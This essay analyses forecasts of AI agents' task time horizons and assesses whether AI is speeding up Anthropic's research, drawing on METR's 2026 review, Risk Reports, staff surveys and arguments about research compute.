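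Comparing repeated attempts at the same task can help show how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, both attempts will succeed half the time.

Zhao turned this into a test of Ord's mechanism. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two one-hour attempts both succeed should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. A higher chance of two successes would suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, and a lower chance would suggest that it falls.

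In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. In the older set of tasks, the rate seemed to rise for the five best models. In the newer set, by the same test, it seemed to rise for three of the five leading models with enough data. But when Zhao used every pair of attempts and only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

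These results also depend on treating a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start, in ways that human working time doesn't capture. METR's data can't be used to tell which is true because they don't include the same task at different lengths. Researchers could test this by stopping the same long task at different points, running each version many times, and inserting mistakes to see whether agents recover.

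### What happens when compute grows more slowly

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line to October 2028 and predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that this forecast didn't account for what drives the trend. The fitted line would be the same whether companies planned to keep increasing their compute or to stop.

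Whitfill and colleagues built a causal model instead. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency improves as researchers use compute for experiments. In terms of logarithmic growth rates,

growth in horizon = a × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

growth in efficiency = b × growth in experimental compute.

Here a measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and b how strongly efficiency responds to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then

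growth in horizon = a × (1 + b) × g.

Halving g halves the growth rate, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen months. In this model, compute ultimately produces all the growth, even though the accounting would attribute part of it to algorithms.

The equation for time horizons was checked on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute, so comparing them is close to an experiment on compute alone. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. One slope fitted both families well, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The check covered only two families, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. It also didn't test the other equation, in which efficiency grows only as fast as experimental compute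 allows.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, which implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. They projected that models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for more distant milestones, because more of the remaining growth takes place after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every seven months, and that growth halves after three years:

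| | 6 more doublings | 10 more doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays the same | 42 months | 70 months |
| Growth halves after 36 months | 48 months | 104 months |
| Delay | 6 months | 34 months |

The size of the delay also depends on the assumptions. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. If human researchers contribute separately from compute, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute.

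The 2024 acceleration is a more serious problem for this model. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. If horizons grew in proportion to compute, they should have grown at a roughly constant rate too. Either the acceleration is an artefact, or something the model leaves out produced it. For instance, companies might have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

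Such a shift can't continue forever. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and its share grows tenfold each year. After two years it would use all the training compute, and could then grow only as fast as the total. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, if reinforcement learning or inference compute produced the recent speed-up, growth may return to its pre-2024 rate once companies can no longer expand them so quickly. Models would keep their gains. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would still be about 10 times as long as on the old trend.

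By the autumn of 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizons showed such a slowdown. This is evidence that companies had not yet reached a limit, but it doesn't show whether they will reach one later.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers why Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend in spring 2026. The model cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. If an unusually big increase in training compute explained the jump, Anthropic had brought later progress forward and could not keep increasing compute at that rate. If models had instead learned general skills for handling long tasks, the faster pace should continue. Todd thought chance or extra compute was the most plausible explanation, but could not rule out the others from one model.

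## Internal company data: how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI?

AI may also be speeding up its own development. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write most of its code and to help with much of its research, so a better model could help its staff build the next one sooner. The company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for this called "dramatic acceleration". Roughly, Anthropic crosses it when AI makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI.

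A company can go twice as fast as it did last year without crossing that threshold, because the two comparisons have different denominators:

measured acceleration = rate now / rate earlier

speed-up due to AI = rate now / rate now without AI.

Anthropic can estimate its measured acceleration from its own records, but to estimate the speed-up due to AI, it also needs to know how fast its models would improve without AI. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, so the measured acceleration is 2. If they would still gain 10 without AI, the speed-up due to AI is also 2. If they would gain 16 without AI, because the company has hired well and bought more chips, the speed-up is only 1.25. If they would gain only 8, because good ideas have become harder to find, it is 2.5. And if progress would otherwise have halved, AI could double the speed of research without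 any measured acceleration.

The cause matters because hiring more people raises the rate once, while AI that speeds up research can help build better AI, which may raise the rate again.

### Anthropic's statements during 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its models, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated any of it. METR accepted that the risk was low on the basis of other evidence, including its own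 tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

In the spring, Anthropic reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what this could mean. On a strict reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic also had reason for caution. When it followed up several internal claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first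 thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it.

By August it was much less clear whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in that month's Risk Report that its research was significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models now did so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer detect improvements.

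According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the uncertainty in such an estimate is far larger than 0.03.

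In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published that review on 5 November 2026, together with a much broader study of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

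Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share.

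METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The public version is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

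METR's judgement has some value even though outsiders haven't seen the evidence behind it. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they are less likely to have read one into ambiguous data. But outsiders can't try a different analysis without the data. If Anthropic agrees with METR, that adds little independent support, because both would be relying on the same internal records.

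### Did Anthropic speed up?

METR measured the acceleration with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the result Mowshowitz quotes, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

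The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice METR made in its analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 given earlier in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

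Unreleased models can also create an artefact. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after training ends. If an analyst dates public models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points will appear three months too early and the line will bend upwards. The analyst has to date both groups by the same event.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Another possibility is that other companies sped up less. That would fit Epoch's index, where the best score by any public model has risen in a straight line since September 2024. A company catching up with the leaders can accelerate even if the leaders do not.

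The index may also exaggerate the improvement in wider research ability, because it consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check. METR thought that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. The estimate could also be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, lists signs that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and that the index had sometimes underestimated growth in real-world effects. Anthropic probably did speed up. A factor of two is a reasonable central estimate for the company's own models, although 1.4 would not be surprising.

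### Where the 80% comes from

METR thought that most of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports METR's rough guess as 80%. Unlike the 1.9 figure, the 80% has no confidence interval, because METR reached it by weighing several kinds of evidence.

METR was most confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Later figures from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, are consistent with this. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, says he disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. But better algorithms could have come from Claude's help, talented new employees or running more experiments, so ruling out training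 compute still leaves several explanations.

The October 2025 breakpoint, when scores began to rise faster, is poor evidence that AI caused the acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. If so, the faster rise may have been due mainly to other causes when it began and mainly to AI a year later.

METR also relied on interviews and surveys, which it considered consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Staff said Claude helped mainly as an assistant and rarely contributed fully autonomously. The METR team still disagreed among themselves after seeing the internal evidence, according to the translation on uncutnews.ch.

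The two headline figures do not by themselves put Anthropic over its threshold. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes added 0.18. The rate without the additional AI help would then be 1.18, and the speed-up would be

1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6.

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.1 at the upper end.

However, Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the earlier rate includes some help from it. If that help had made research 1.2 times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Small changes in the assumptions can put the company on either side of that threshold.

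### Why staff reports of a 12-fold gain are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Infobae, they estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while The Indian Express reports an average of about 12 times for people using the most capable internal model. That average was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

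METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered them without much effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Suppose an employee spends 40% of the week on tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest on work that it doesn't affect. The same work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/12 = 0.63 of a week, so the employee is only about 1.6 times as fast overall. The employee may also spend the time saved on less valuable tasks.

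People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's summary.

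That trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. The programmers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026, so we can't infer from their slowdown how current models affect speed. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, but dividing a 12-fold gain by the same factor would still leave an 8-fold gain.

In METR's later survey (2026), estimates of AI's effect depended heavily on the question. Participants said AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown, but it measured time instead of value and tested different people.

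Some of Anthropic's other measures don't depend on how productive people feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that it still implies a large gain, because eight times as much code made researchers more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI writes ten lines where a person would have written five, the gain would be smaller. Kwa noted that some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

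Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" work when it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Nobody can convert the 26% directly into a speed-up, because supervision takes time and Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead. If Claude did its 26% without taking any human time and nothing else changed, people would finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, and research would be 1.35 times as fast.

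To get from productive researchers to faster progress, one also has to allow for the computation they need for experiments. Greenblatt used the formula

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by people and by AI, and compute means only the computation used for research. "Progress" here means the rate at which software improves. If compute stays the same and labour rises 12-fold, progress becomes 12^0.55 = 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR measured. A 1.9-fold acceleration from labour alone would require researchers to become about 3.2 times as productive.

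OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what the company's researchers said they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months, a question that doesn't require them to estimate speed. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute reduces progress to 0.7^0.45 = 85% of its previous rate, so the agents would provide a speed-up of about 1.17. Losing 40% of labour gives 1.32. The formula may be wrong, and people may find it hard to imagine such trades, but these answers suggest a much smaller gain than the polls at Anthropic.

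### Was research compute the missing cause?

METR's confidence about training compute applies only to the compute used to train finished models. Karthik Tadepalli argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026) that the compute used for experiments may have been an important cause. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas and write the code to test them faster, they need more compute to run the tests, and their company has a strong incentive to buy it. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once experimental compute is taken into account.

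His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which an extra unit of compute adds progress in proportion to

(labour / compute)^0.55.

If AI doubles labour, each unit of compute becomes more valuable. If the price of compute is constant, the company profits from buying more until the ratio of compute to labour returns to its old value, which means doubling compute too. Progress then doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. In logarithms, labour contributes 55% of that growth and compute 45%.

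According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI leaves 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. The other 20% is unexplained.

The split depends on how much compute Anthropic actually added. If labour rises by a factor of K but compute by only K^x, labour's share of their combined effect is

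0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x).

AI's share is 55% if the company scales compute fully (x = 1), 71% if x is 0.5, and 80% if x is about 0.31. Barlark reports that Tadepalli thought it implausible that Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He acknowledged, though, that extra chips may become more expensive as the company seeks more, or may have to be taken from training and customers. On his figures, AI's share reaches 80% if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold every time research compute doubles, which is steep but not impossible when chips are scarce.

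Tadepalli's argument is better supported by incentives than by records of what Anthropic did. One employee told METR, in a comment quoted by Barlark, that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Amazon's Project Rainier, a very large group of chips that Anthropic uses, became available in the second half of 2025, close to the start of the acceleration. More compute for experiments is therefore a plausible cause.

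The public spending figures can't show how much growth in research compute contributed to the acceleration. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so research compute may have grown faster or more slowly than the total. Tadepalli's explanation also requires research compute to have grown faster than before. If it had been growing fourfold a year all along while the rate of progress was steady, the same growth would not explain why progress became faster after October 2025.

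### The answer depends on what "without AI" means

Even perfect records would not establish a single figure for AI's share of the acceleration. Suppose AI doubles labour, Anthropic doubles its research compute in response, and progress rises from 1 to 2. Doubling only labour would raise progress to 1.46, and doubling only compute would raise it to 1.37.

| Comparison | Progress | AI's share of the gain |
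|---|---|---|
| Add AI but keep the old amount of compute | 1 to 1.46 | 46% |
| Take AI away but keep the extra compute | 2 to 1.37 | 63% |
| Take away AI and the compute bought because of it | 2 to 1 | 100% |

The first two shares average 55%, the same figure we get using logarithms. Tadepalli's "less than half" comes from applying that 55% to only 80% of the acceleration. METR could reasonably give AI more credit, as in the last row, if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful. According to Barlark, Tadepalli himself suggested that METR might have counted the effect of research compute this way.

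If Anthropic would have bought the compute even without AI, AI makes research 2 / 1.37 = 1.46 times as fast, which is well below the company's threshold of 2. If it would not have, the speed-up is exactly 2.

A government deciding whether to limit research compute needs instead to compare progress with and without the extra compute, keeping AI in both cases. In this example, cancelling the extra compute reduces progress from 2 to 1.46, which removes 54% of the gain. Taking away only AI would remove 63%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because each input makes the other more useful. Tadepalli can therefore be right that limits on research compute would slow progress considerably, even if AI was the reason Anthropic wanted so much compute.

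Anthropic could help resolve this by disclosing how its research compute has grown and why it bought that compute, but this information is commercially sensitive. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also said the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.
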